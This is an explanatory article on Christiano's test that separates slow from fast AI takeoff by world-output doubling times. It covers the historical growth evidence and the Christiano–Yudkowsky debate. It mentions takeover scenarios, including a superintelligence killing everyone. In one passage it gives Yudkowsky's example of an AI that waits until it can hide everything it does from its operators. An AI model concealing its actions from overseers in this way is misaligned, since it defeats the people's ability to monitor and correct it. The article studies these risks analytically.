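# Christiano's GDP-doubling test for slow and fast AI takeoff

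## What the test says and why Christiano expects a slow takeoff

In writing on AI risk, *takeoff* means the transition from AI with modest influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. People who expect a takeoff have long disagreed about its speed, and they lacked a shared way to tell a slow one from a fast one. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, says the criteria for whether takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend), proposed a criterion in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that anyone with economic statistics could apply. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It is fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling.

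The test only defines slow and fast takeoff, so people can use it whatever they expect to happen. Christiano also predicted a slow takeoff, and he considered world output a good indicator of things that matter more, such as military advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, disputes the prediction, while Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, disputes the use of output as the indicator.

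### World output and its doubling time

Gross world product (GWP), also called world output or world GDP, is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. On 4 December 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, projected that GWP would grow by 3.2% in 2026 and by 3.3% in each of the next two years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The International Monetary Fund's October forecast for 2026 was 3.1%, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

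Doubling time is how long output takes to double. At a steady annual growth rate *g*, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, or about 23 years at 3% and 22 years at 3.2%. By the same formula, Christiano's eight-year doubling requires growth of about 9% a year, his four-year doubling 19%, his two-year doubling 41%, and his one-year doubling 100%.

Even the "slow" milestone would require the world economy to grow at about six times its current rate for four years in a row. Xinhua reports that the OECD estimates AI, at current levels of adoption, could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people used it more widely and intensively. Even with the top of that range added to current projections, growth would stay below 4%.

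### The exact reading

Christiano stated the test as a forecast that "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" will come "before the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles".

In Christiano's test, "before" means that the four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Kokotajlo states this reading explicitly in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*.

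On the looser reading, where the four-year interval need only end before the one-year interval ends, almost any growing economy would pass the test, because the four-year interval can include most of the one-year interval. Suppose growth runs at 3% a year for years and then leaps overnight to 100%. The first one-year doubling ends twelve months after the leap. But output also doubles over the four-year window that ends about ten and a half months after the leap, since that window includes most of the explosive year and about three years of ordinary growth. The four-year doubling therefore ends some seven weeks earlier, even though the takeoff is extremely abrupt. The intervals must be kept separate for the test to distinguish slow takeoffs from fast ones.

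### Three paths from 3% growth

Suppose growth starts at 3% a year, the same rate as in earlier years, and changes only at the start of each year. An interval may begin on any day, since Christiano does not mention calendar years in the test.

| Growth rate in successive years | Start of the first one-year doubling | Growth over the four years before that | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 12, 24, 48, 96, 192% | early in the 96% year | about 2.2-fold | slow |
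| 3, 9, 27, 81, 243% | about two months into the 81% year | about 1.6-fold | fast |
| 3%, then 100% | first day of the 100% year | about 1.1-fold | fast |

On the first path, the growth rate doubles every year. Output does not quite double in the 96% year, but it does double in the twelve months starting two or three weeks into that year, because they include some of the much faster growth that follows. By the start of those twelve months, output has already more than doubled in four years, so takeoff is slow. On the second path, the growth rate triples every year, and the economy passes through the intermediate speeds too quickly to complete a four-year doubling. The direct jump has no intermediate speeds at all. Among paths where the growth rate multiplies by a constant factor each year, the dividing line is a factor of a little over 2.2. The test therefore separates two kinds of very rapid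 acceleration, and even a "slow" takeoff can take growth from 3% to 96% in five years.

The second path also shows that the result can depend on which periods are compared. A statistician who compared only whole calendar years would place the first one-year doubling in the year of 243% growth, find that output had grown about 2.6-fold over the four years before it, and call the takeoff slow. Classifying a takeoff near the line between slow and fast would therefore require figures more frequent than annual ones, or an agreed rule for reading the annual ones.

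In a reply to the post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, Christiano works through a related example based on AI's own output. He assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is one unit, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from one unit to three, taking the total from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 of what it was at the start of the year, and the total was barely more than one unit. Growth from there to two units is almost a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest, so takeoff is narrowly slow. Christiano concludes that in this model the question is roughly whether AI output grows by more or less than a factor of three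 a year. This is the growth rate of AI output, not of the whole economy, which triples on the second path in the table.

The original forecast has a companion clause, "we'll see an 8 year doubling before a 2 year doubling", and so on for other pairs in the same ratio. The two clauses can classify the same path differently. The first path in the table is slow by the four-year-and-one-year test but fast by the eight-year-and-two-year one. Its first two-year doubling begins a couple of months into the 24% year, and output has grown only about 1.5-fold over the eight years before that. Growth starting from 3% spends very little time near 9%, the rate that doubles output in about eight years. From where the world economy now stands, the companion clause is therefore harder to satisfy on paths like this, but forecasters have not treated it as harder. On the prediction site Metaculus, 45 forecasters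 put 61% on the companion clause in *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), while 221 put 57% on the main one in *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018). The small gap means little because the two groups are different. Debate has centred on the four-year and one-year pair, and "slow" and "fast" refer to that pair from here on.

### Rebounds, and worlds with no one-year doubling

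Christiano's test makes no exception for recoveries. If a war or a pandemic halved world output and the economy regained its old level within twelve months, output would have doubled in a year. If no four-year doubling had come before, the test, read literally, would count this as a fast takeoff, even though AI had nothing to do with it. A recovery spread over four years could likewise be wrongly counted as a slow takeoff.

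The natural fix is to measure against the previous peak, so an interval counts as a doubling only if output at its end is at least twice the highest level reached before it began. Forecasters already use similar wording. One question listed on Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) is about the year in which world GDP will first exceed 130% of "its highest level from any previous year". Similarly, a commenter on Kokotajlo's essay discounts the growth around 1350 as an artefact of recovery from disasters. The fix seems faithful to what Christiano meant, since a takeoff is supposed to raise output to levels the world has not reached before.

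It is less obvious how to apply the test if output never doubles within a year. If growth rises to 25% a year and stays there, output doubles within four years but never within one. It is reasonable to call this a slow takeoff, because the four-year doubling came without a one-year doubling before it, but Christiano's forecast would be only half right, since he expects a one-year doubling too. If growth stays near 3% forever, neither doubling occurs, and it is sensible to say that the test has no result. It would be absurd to call this a "fast takeoff" because no four-year doubling came first.

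The test is hard to apply if AI kills everyone, because nobody would be left to record a doubling. Yudkowsky mainly expects this outcome. In a passage-by-passage commentary on Christiano's post from September 2021, published with the conversation that followed (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he predicts that growth will stay at around 5% a year until a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything, kills everyone within seconds. If an AI that consumes the solar system over a few days counts as the first one-year doubling, he is happy to argue that no four-year doubling will precede it. Anyone who wants to bet on the test would first need to agree on whether such an event counts.

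Metaculus forecasters do not seem to have settled the issue. They give a 57% chance that a four-year doubling will come before an explosive one, on a question scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2050. That outcome requires a four-year doubling by then, but 92 forecasters on a separate question give only a 43% chance of any four-year doubling before 2050. Differences between the two groups of forecasters may explain some of the gap. Many people may also be answering the first question conditionally, as "if there is an explosive doubling, will a slower one have come first?" That is probably the more useful question, and it is close to the one Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about.

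### Christiano's two premises

Christiano's prediction rests on two premises. The first is that a worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so before an incredibly intelligent AI exists, "we will probably have a slightly worse AI". The second is that the slightly worse AI would "radically transform the world", bringing growth and military capabilities nearly as great as the better system would. If both hold, the transformation is well under way before the most powerful systems arrive. Christiano applies this argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

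The doubling test also depends on an assumption about time. A slightly worse AI that appeared a week before the better one would satisfy the first premise but have no visible effect on GWP. Christiano supposes that very powerful AI could first raise growth to, say, 50% a year, short of the 100% needed for a one-year doubling. He guesses that the gap between these two stages will be years, rather than months or decades. If growth jumped from 3% to 50%, held there, and then rose to 100%, just over a year and a half at 50% would be enough to complete a four-year doubling in time. Six months would be far too short. Much of Christiano's disagreement with Yudkowsky is about the length of this gap. Yudkowsky grants that there will always be some precursor, but thinks it may appear only hours before the decisive system and change little in the meantime.

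Christiano says in the post that he thinks an *intelligence explosion* is very likely. This is a feedback process in which AI improves AI, with each generation speeding up the next. But he disagrees that it would start in an otherwise ordinary world. He is also not especially confident about the four-year doubling. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. In the later reply under *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, Christiano raised this to 40–50%, with most of that probability on scenarios close to the line between slow and fast.

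Christiano cares about takeoff speed because it changes the world in which people will have to deal with AGI. In a fast takeoff, AGI arrives in a world much like the present, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a large enough lead to dominate everyone else. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems have already upended the economy and probably alarmed the public by the time AGI arrives. Governments will have had some time to understand what is happening, and researchers will have had a chance to try safety approaches on systems that matter. Christiano does not find this especially comforting, because they will have only a few years, with the world changing quickly throughout, and he thinks people could easily fail to use that time unless they prepare in advance.

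### "Slower takeoff means faster progress"

Christiano gave one part of his post the paradoxical heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress." He meant that the two sides mostly agree about the world after superintelligence but disagree about the world before it. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI will have had a larger effect by the time superintelligence arrives than people who expect a fast one do. Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023) makes the same point with two superimposed curves, where the "slow" one is higher throughout.

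For example, the first path in the table can be compared with an economy that grows at 3% a year and then jumps suddenly to explosive growth on the same date, the start of the 192% year. Over the preceding six years, the gradual economy grows about 4.4-fold, while the other grows by a fifth.

Yudkowsky calls the phrasing "disingenuous" because the date on which superintelligence becomes reachable depends on how AI capabilities grow, which is what the two sides disagree about. Counting from 2021, when he was writing, slow-takeoff views usually put AI's large effects later than his own view does. On the graph he considers correct, the slow line begins to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and peaks later.

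The calculation again supports Christiano on his own terms, but the result reverses if both accelerations begin on the same day. After five years, the economy that jumped to 100% annual growth and stayed there is 32 times its old size, while the gradual one is about 4.3 times its old size. So the slogan is true only if the two accelerations are lined up by when they end. That comparison is reasonable for Christiano's purpose, since he wants to know what sort of world AGI will arrive in. But the slogan doesn't support the different claim that people who believe in slow takeoff expect more from AI in the next few years than Yudkowsky does, though a casual reader could easily take it that way.

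The label "slow" has caused more confusion than the slogan. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as AI Impacts summarises it, had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for one lasting months or years, and "fast" for one lasting minutes to days. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense can take about five years, which is closer to Bostrom's "moderate".

Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complained on LessWrong that this use of "slow" had wasted a great deal of time. Raemon had long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took longer on the calendar, and suspected that Christiano had encouraged the mix-up because he expected takeoff to be both smooth and relatively late. But a smooth takeoff need not be late, and Raemon leans weakly towards thinking it could end sooner, because AI would feed into further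 AI development all along. Raemon also worried that policymakers new to the subject would hear "slow" and conclude that they had plenty of time, and proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead.

One commenter pointed out that "fast" makes sense to someone thinking about the slope of the curve, but still wanted a term like "slow doubling before faster doubling". That phrase is clumsy, but it is the only suggestion that describes Christiano's criterion. "Smooth" does not quite match it. Most people would call a path on which growth runs 3, 9, 27, 81, 243% smooth, because it has no sudden leap to an explosive rate, but it is a fast takeoff by the doubling test.

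## Has the world economy ever sped up this abruptly?

World output has never doubled in a single year, so Christiano's fast takeoff has no literal precedent. But the same pattern may have occurred over longer periods. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), whose corresponding author was Kokotajlo, generalised the test to cover any case where output doubled in *n* years without first completing a doubling in 4*n* years or less. Setting *n* to one gives Christiano's original criterion.

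The study used GWP estimates from Wikipedia. The economic historian Brad De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, had produced most of them. AI Impacts found two exceptions:

- Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, output doubled in 6,000 years, with no known earlier doubling in 24,000. Records from before 10,000 BC are sparse, so this case is less certain. Growth at the pace of the preceding 15,000 years would have taken about 45,000 years to double output.

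The growth after 1300 is a possible third case, because output doubled within 300 years after not doubling in the previous 1,200. But under the test, the slower doubling can come at any earlier time, and output did double in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. In De Long's figures, it doubled even faster between 1000 and 500 BC. Some of the growth after 1300 was a rebound, since output had fallen by about a fifth between 1100 and 1300.

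The Industrial Revolution is not an exception either. The table compares the four cases, using De Long's preferred series and assuming steady growth between his entries. The 45,000-year figure is AI Impacts' estimate.

| Start of doubling | Time taken | Fastest earlier doubling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 5,900 years | 45,000 years or more | over 7 |
| 4000 BC | 960 years | 5,500 years | nearly 6 |
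| AD 1300 | 230 years | 430 years | under 2 |
| AD 1800 | 48 years | 130 years | under 3 |

No starting date around the Industrial Revolution gives a ratio above about three. De Long's preferred series even exaggerates the acceleration compared with his alternatives, because it includes a fourfold gain since 1800 from new kinds of goods. Growth had already picked up in the centuries before 1800, so the economy passed through intermediate growth rates.

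The two exceptions are also closer to one case than two. The doubling that began in 4000 BC started roughly when the previous one ended, and both were part of the long transition from foraging to farming.

### How far to trust the early figures

De Long estimated world output by multiplying population estimates from Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) by an estimated income per person. For the years before 1820, he inferred income from the speed of population growth, using a relationship that held from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War. His estimates of income per person rise only from $93 in 10,000 BC to $113 in 3000 BC, in 1990 dollars. The exceptions therefore depend mostly on the population estimates, which rise from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 7 million in 4000 BC and 14 million in 3000 BC.

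Those numbers are partly guesswork. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC, a period that covers both exceptions, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population atlas Kremer used, wrote that they had not often "pulled numbers out of the sky" for their early figures, as quoted in David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020).

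Other datasets offer little independent confirmation. De Long found that most authorities agree closely on early population, but warned that this doesn't make them correct. One estimate for around 5000 BC is about eight times the others. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a review of the available sources, identified only two estimates of long-run world output that came close to best practice, De Long's and Angus Maddison's. Maddison also relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500.

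The exception that AI Impacts dates to 4000 BC only narrowly qualifies. Output had grown about 1.8-fold over the previous 4,000 years, and that would have been a doubling if the figure for 8000 BC were just a tenth lower. Starting in 5000 BC gives a much clearer case. If growth was steady between entries, output then doubled in about 1,400 years, after growing only 1.4-fold over the previous 5,600. So the exception doesn't depend on one borderline figure, but how abrupt it looks does depend on a few entries a thousand years or more apart.

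The earlier exception has a different weakness. The population series changes source at 10,000 BC, and the two sources disagree about the level. Without an adjustment for this, the series shows population growing by only a fifth between 25,000 and 10,000 BC. To avoid the problem, Kremer calculated growth over that period from the older source alone, which gives about 60%. At that rate population doubles in roughly 22,000 years, just under the 24,000-year limit. The series can't show whether growth continued at that rate for long enough, because it has only one entry between 300,000 and 10,000 BC.

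In a May 2020 note, AI Impacts described the spreadsheet behind the study as "temporarily wrong", and the note was still there after the page's last update that September. But both exceptions can be found directly in De Long's table.

### What steady acceleration would allow

Kremer and Roodman have modelled history as one long acceleration. In its simplest form, output *Y* follows the equation

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1 + *B*)

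where *a* is a positive constant. The growth rate is then *aY*^*B*. If *B* is zero, the growth rate is constant. If *B* is above zero, growth is *hyperbolic*, meaning that its percentage rate rises as the economy gets larger.

Integrating the equation from *Y* to 2*Y* gives the time a doubling takes:

*T* = (1 − 2^(−*B*)) / (*aBY*^*B*)

The next doubling starts from 2*Y* instead of *Y*, so the time shrinks by a factor of 2^*B*. An *n*-year doubling therefore follows one that took 2^*B* × *n* years, and takeoff is slow as long as 2^*B* is at most 4, which means *B* is at most 2. This holds for every *n*, so an economy with *B* at most 2 also satisfies Christiano's companion clause about eight-year and two-year doublings.

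Kremer argues for a value of 1, though for population rather than output. In his model, each person is equally likely to invent something, and everyone can use each invention. A larger population therefore improves technology faster, and better technology supports a larger population, so the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. In the simple version of the model, income per person stays constant, so output follows the same pattern.

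Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated *B* for world output since 10,000 BC at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. He used a model in which random shocks affect later growth. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, an earlier and simpler analysis of De Long's data, implies a value between 0.5 and 0.75.

| Value of *B* | Length of each doubling relative to the next | Growth in the four years before the first one-year doubling |
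|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (Roodman) | 1.5 times | 4.4-fold |
| 1 (Kremer) | 2 times | 3-fold |
| 2 (dividing line) | 4 times | 2-fold |

A fast takeoff would therefore be a departure even from a historical trend of accelerating growth. It would require the growth rate to more than quadruple each time output doubled, whereas Roodman estimates that it rises by about half. Continued hyperbolic growth would be a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, although people sometimes treat a fast takeoff as its natural continuation. This is true even though Roodman's fitted model has output reaching infinity in a median year of 2047. Roodman interprets the infinity as a sign that growth could rise dramatically, or that the world economy is unstable and could collapse, rather than as a literal forecast.

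However, the trend is an average, and random shocks can produce a sharper jump than the trend alone would. Roodman checked his model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and simulating what came next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The four most recent figures, from 1990 onwards, were unusually low. If output had followed a smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047, with *B* at 0.55, it would have grown by about 6.5% in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate, so the world economy would have to speed up considerably just to return to the trend.

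### Separate growth modes

Robin Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, reads the same history as a series of jumps. Growth is roughly exponential within each era until a much faster mode of growth replaces it. In his preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and will double every 6.3 years once industry fully dominates. The model estimates that the switch to farming was sharp and the switch to industry gradual, which matches the pattern of exceptions. But Hanson fitted the model mainly to De Long's figures, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

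On this reading, a fast takeoff could repeat something that has already happened, depending partly on the speed of the next growth mode. In Christiano's example under *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, AI output grows alongside human output, and the line between slow and fast takeoff is AI output that triples every year, or doubles about every seven and a half months. Hanson's simpler model also has the modes growing side by side. It gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on which past jump repeats. The two shorter times would produce a fast takeoff. The two longer ones would produce a four-year doubling or something close to it, but never a complete one-year doubling. Hanson's preferred model gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

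These projections assume that future jumps will resemble a very small number of past ones. In *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess but sees no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern. He thinks that if history does consist of separate modes, explosive growth this century would still be plausible, though the case for it would be somewhat weaker.

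Garfinkel doubts there was a long hyperbolic trend. He thinks the acceleration around the Industrial Revolution could just as well have been a one-off transition. When he estimated the exponent from population data up to 1700, the confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which is consistent with steady exponential growth. He puts little weight on this result because he considers the data unreliable.

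Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether *B* equals 1, even though any value above zero gives accelerating growth. He also objected that judging how well a model fits requires specifying how random errors enter it. But he agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and put significant weight on the possibility that those episodes are all in the past. Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, argued that three separate exponentials need more parameters than continuous acceleration and fit the data after 1500 poorly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials.

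Their disagreement matters more for whether growth will accelerate again than for the trend's result on the doubling test. Whether *B* is 0, 0.55 or 1, each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before. A fast takeoff needs a jump above the trend, and the best historical candidate for one is still the transition to farming.

### What the farming precedent says about AI

Christiano once said he had set his threshold roughly to exceed any plausible historical precedent. After another participant in the discussion pointed out the AI Impacts study, he agreed that this was wrong. He then said he had intended the threshold to be faster than historical precedent, but that it was probably similar to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times. That scale is about right, since a 6,000-year doubling would have to happen 6,000 times faster to fit into one year. Christiano didn't remember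 exactly how he had chosen the threshold. He expected better data to make the early accelerations look less sharp, but thought a factor of four would still not look especially extreme.

The farming case weakens the argument that a fast takeoff is implausible because nothing like it has ever happened, but it isn't enough to estimate how likely one is. The two exceptions come from one transition and one set of rough estimates, and counting the Industrial Revolution as well gives only two transitions, one abrupt and one gradual. The timescales also differ. Building power stations, factories and supply chains may take several years however capable AI is, and such delays could spread growth out enough to allow a four-year doubling, whereas they would make no visible difference over a thousand years.

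Hanson's explanation for why one switch was sharper than the other may be more useful than the count. Farming competed with hunting for the same land and labour, and largely replaced it. Industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and industrial technology improved farming. A switch to an AI economy that could expand without human workers would be more like the switch to farming. If the AI economy still depended on people for essential tasks, the change would be more like the switch to industry.

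## Will a four-year doubling come first?

The farming precedent doesn't settle Christiano's forecast, and he and Yudkowsky argued mainly about how AI itself will develop. Christiano thinks slightly worse systems will transform the economy before the best ones exist. Yudkowsky objected to nearly every step of this argument in his September 2021 commentary and predicted ordinary growth until a sudden catastrophe.

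### Precursors with little impact

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse system nearly always comes first, but he denies that a system with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. He argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but have never got a tenth of the way to the Moon. An hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost did. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

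A small gain in ability can also cause a large change in behaviour. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI holds back when it can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators, because it would still get caught, but acts once it can hide everything.

Christiano had answered the chimpanzee example in his original post, arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could unlock abilities it had never selected for. AI developers, however, are trying to make their systems useful, and they will take any easy improvement as soon as they find it. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still proves that some small design changes have enormous effects, whatever evolution was selecting for.

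In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander scales the evolutionary gap between chimpanzees and humans to the history of AI. The gap is about seven million years, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of AI's history, counted from 1955, is about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so going from that level to human level in a year would be a fast takeoff. Alexander calls the comparison forced and thinks the chimpanzee case deserves little weight.

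The two men also disagreed about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which Yudkowsky considers a break in the trend. Christiano attributed the jump to a large lab entering a field where individual programmers had set the pace. He expected companies to have spent trillions of dollars on AI before AGI arrives, which would leave few cheap breakthroughs. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending went from $100 billion over the field's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year.

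Yudkowsky doubted that the money would go to the right approach. The Wright brothers' aeroplane came from a tiny share of all spending on transport, and one AI company could likewise spend $1 billion on the crucial approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it.

His examples show that abrupt jumps happen, but he picked them because they were abrupt, and Alexander lists gradual cases, such as chess engines and ships. The abrupt examples are stronger evidence against a slow takeoff than against gradual progress in general, because a slow takeoff requires the nearly-as-good system to be in wide use for years.

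### Thresholds in self-improvement

Yudkowsky's second objection is that feedback loops can behave very differently on either side of a threshold. In a nuclear pile, each fission releases neutrons that trigger more fissions. If each fission triggers 0.999 more on average, a single fission leads to about 1,000 in total and the reaction dies out. At 1.001, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold between two systems with almost the same design.

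Christiano argues that AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before it is great at it. He expects AI to double the speed of AI research at some point, double it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. In his view, AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, long before it could double its own abilities in ten seconds. Yudkowsky thought the mediocre stage might last a month or an hour.

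METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recently estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. These estimates suggest that, at one leading company, AI that is moderately good at speeding up research has arrived well before AI that can replace human researchers, as Christiano predicted. But world output is still growing at about 3% a year, as Yudkowsky predicted.

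One of Christiano's examples also shows why a smooth feedback loop might not produce a slow takeoff. He describes doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months. If that series continued, all the doublings would fit into 24 months. Something would presumably interrupt it, and AI progress is not the same as economic growth, but a smooth acceleration can still finish in half the time of a four-year doubling.

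### Regulation and slow adoption

Yudkowsky's third objection was that he expected regulation, bureaucracy and slow adoption to keep AI's abilities out of GDP almost until the end. He pointed out that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but then spend years getting permission to sell it. He also argued that governments could double GDP by opening borders and letting people build houses, but they forbid both and would also forbid houses built by AI. He asked where an AI revolution could happen "short of the AI being literally revolutionary enough to overthrow governments".

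Christiano replied by listing factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and data centres. Some places might refuse to build them, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. He also expected people to take gradually less time to put AI to use, so systems of intermediate power would take an intermediate time to spread.

The arithmetic gives Christiano some support, because a four-year doubling doesn't need the whole economy to take part. If 90% of it keeps growing at 3% a year, the other 10% has to grow by 77% a year for total output to double in four years. If the faster-growing part starts at 20% of the economy, it has to grow by 53% a year. These rates are extreme, but no more so than the one-year doubling that both outcomes of the test involve. However, a sector growing this fast would probably cut its prices, which would reduce its weight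 in GDP.

### Does the slow outcome need too many things to go right?

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, combined these objections into a single argument. He was giving his best guess at Yudkowsky's reasoning, and he put Yudkowsky's probability of a slow takeoff at "far less than 30%" because the outcome requires so many separate things:

- World output has to double within one year at some point, and within an earlier four-year period.
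- AI capable of driving the four-year doubling has to be possible before the world ends.
- That AI must not speed up research so much that superintelligence follows in under four years.
- Superintelligence must not arrive within those four years for some other reason.
- Researchers have to choose to develop the intermediate AI, and businesses have to use it for a wide variety of large economic gains.
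- Regulators have to let them.

The first item adds nothing to the case for a fast takeoff. A fast takeoff also requires a one-year doubling, and the earlier four-year doubling is the result that the other conditions are supposed to produce. That leaves six conditions, counting researchers' and businesses' choices separately. If each had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all six holding would be 26%. If they always held or failed together, it would be 80%.

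The truth is probably somewhere in between. If superintelligence is technically much harder to build than economically useful AI, both conditions about its arrival become more likely. Very profitable AI would attract researchers and businesses and give governments a reason to relax their rules. Bensinger recognised that one assumption about the world could make several conditions true at once, but he thought Yudkowsky would find such assumptions unsupported or contrary to the evidence.

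The list is most useful as a reminder that a slow takeoff can fail to happen in several ways, some of which are not fast takeoffs either. For example, if regulators block AI everywhere, neither doubling may happen.

### Looking for a bet

When Yudkowsky and Christiano talked directly, they had trouble finding something to bet on because both expected current trends to continue for the time being. Christiano concluded that Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a hugely profitable AI, though he thought someone might do so with a world-ending one. That ruled out most predictions that anyone could check against financial results.

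Christiano then suggested betting on "10% GWP growth in a year, before doom", which he considered very likely. Yudkowsky disagreed, though he wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. He could win only if the world ended without a year of 10% growth, and by then nobody could pay him. Christiano accepted that they would need some other way to give Yudkowsky credit. A deadline would let Yudkowsky collect if growth stayed low and everyone survived, but the bet would then be partly about when powerful AI arrives.

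Yudkowsky said that his model did not rule out such growth, but that if AI had clearly caused it, he would agree that events sounded "much more like Paul's Prophecy is coming true". The growth would not settle the doubling test, though, because output takes more than seven years to double at 10% a year, and growth could still jump from there straight to 100%.

Alexander reports that they did make a bet three months later, on whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by a set date. Yudkowsky thought this somewhat more likely than Christiano did. The bet tests whether AI can suddenly become good at mathematics, which has little direct bearing on how long the economy takes to double.

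### What people have predicted

The table gives the probabilities people have assigned to the test's outcomes. The dates are approximate for Christiano's second estimate and for the comments by Kokotajlo and about Yudkowsky.

| Forecaster | Date | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2018 | 30% | not stated |
| Christiano | 2023 | 40–50% | not stated |
| Kokotajlo | 2021 | about 85% | not stated |
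| Yudkowsky, as a commenter estimated | 2021 | 80% | 5% |
| Metaculus, as Alexander reported | 2022 | not stated | 69% |
| Metaculus | 2025 | not stated | 57% |

The commenter left 15% for "something else" in Yudkowsky's case. Kokotajlo gave a 70% probability to a fast takeoff in the ordinary sense, and raised it to about 85% for the doubling test because of Bensinger's argument. The Metaculus forecast fell by about four points after the 2021 debate, so Yudkowsky may have persuaded a few people.

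Christiano's revision brought him little closer to Yudkowsky's view, since his probability for the most abrupt scenarios fell below 10% over the same period. He revised his forecast because AI's economic output was already more than tripling each year, a rate above the threshold in his simple model of AI and human output.

He expected the real takeoff to be slower than in that model because people and AI are complements, meaning they produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that one such effect, AI's difficulty with long tasks, would be enough to make takeoff clearly slow. Another participant in the discussion thought complementarity was low enough for forecasters to ignore, but said they would expect a slow takeoff if they changed their mind about this.

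Christiano also said that his most likely scenario had transformative AI arriving in the 2030s rather than the 2020s, which matters a great deal for the doubling test.

### The deadline

Suppose the first one-year doubling begins in January 2031. For a slow takeoff, a four-year doubling has to finish by then, so it has to begin by January 2027, with growth averaging 19% a year. If growth is only 3.3% a year in 2027 and 2028, as the OECD projects, it has to average 37% a year in 2029 and 2030.

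If the one-year doubling came earlier, it would be even harder for a four-year doubling to come first, because part of the four-year window would already have passed at ordinary growth. If *k* years of the window remain and GDP grew 3% a year in the others, it must grow by an average of (2 / 1.03^(4 − *k*))^(1/*k*) − 1 a year over the remaining *k* years to double in four.

| First one-year doubling begins | Average annual growth needed from January 2027 |
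|---|---|
| January 2028 | 83% |
| January 2029 | 37% |
| January 2030 | 25% |
| January 2031 | 19% |

Kokotajlo made the same argument without the arithmetic in a comment around the end of 2024. He thinks world output will double in a year or less once superintelligence exists. A slow takeoff therefore requires weaker systems to be in the economy long enough, and spread widely enough, to double output first. If superintelligence is only a few years away, there isn't enough time for that, so he saw recent AI progress as making a fast takeoff more likely.

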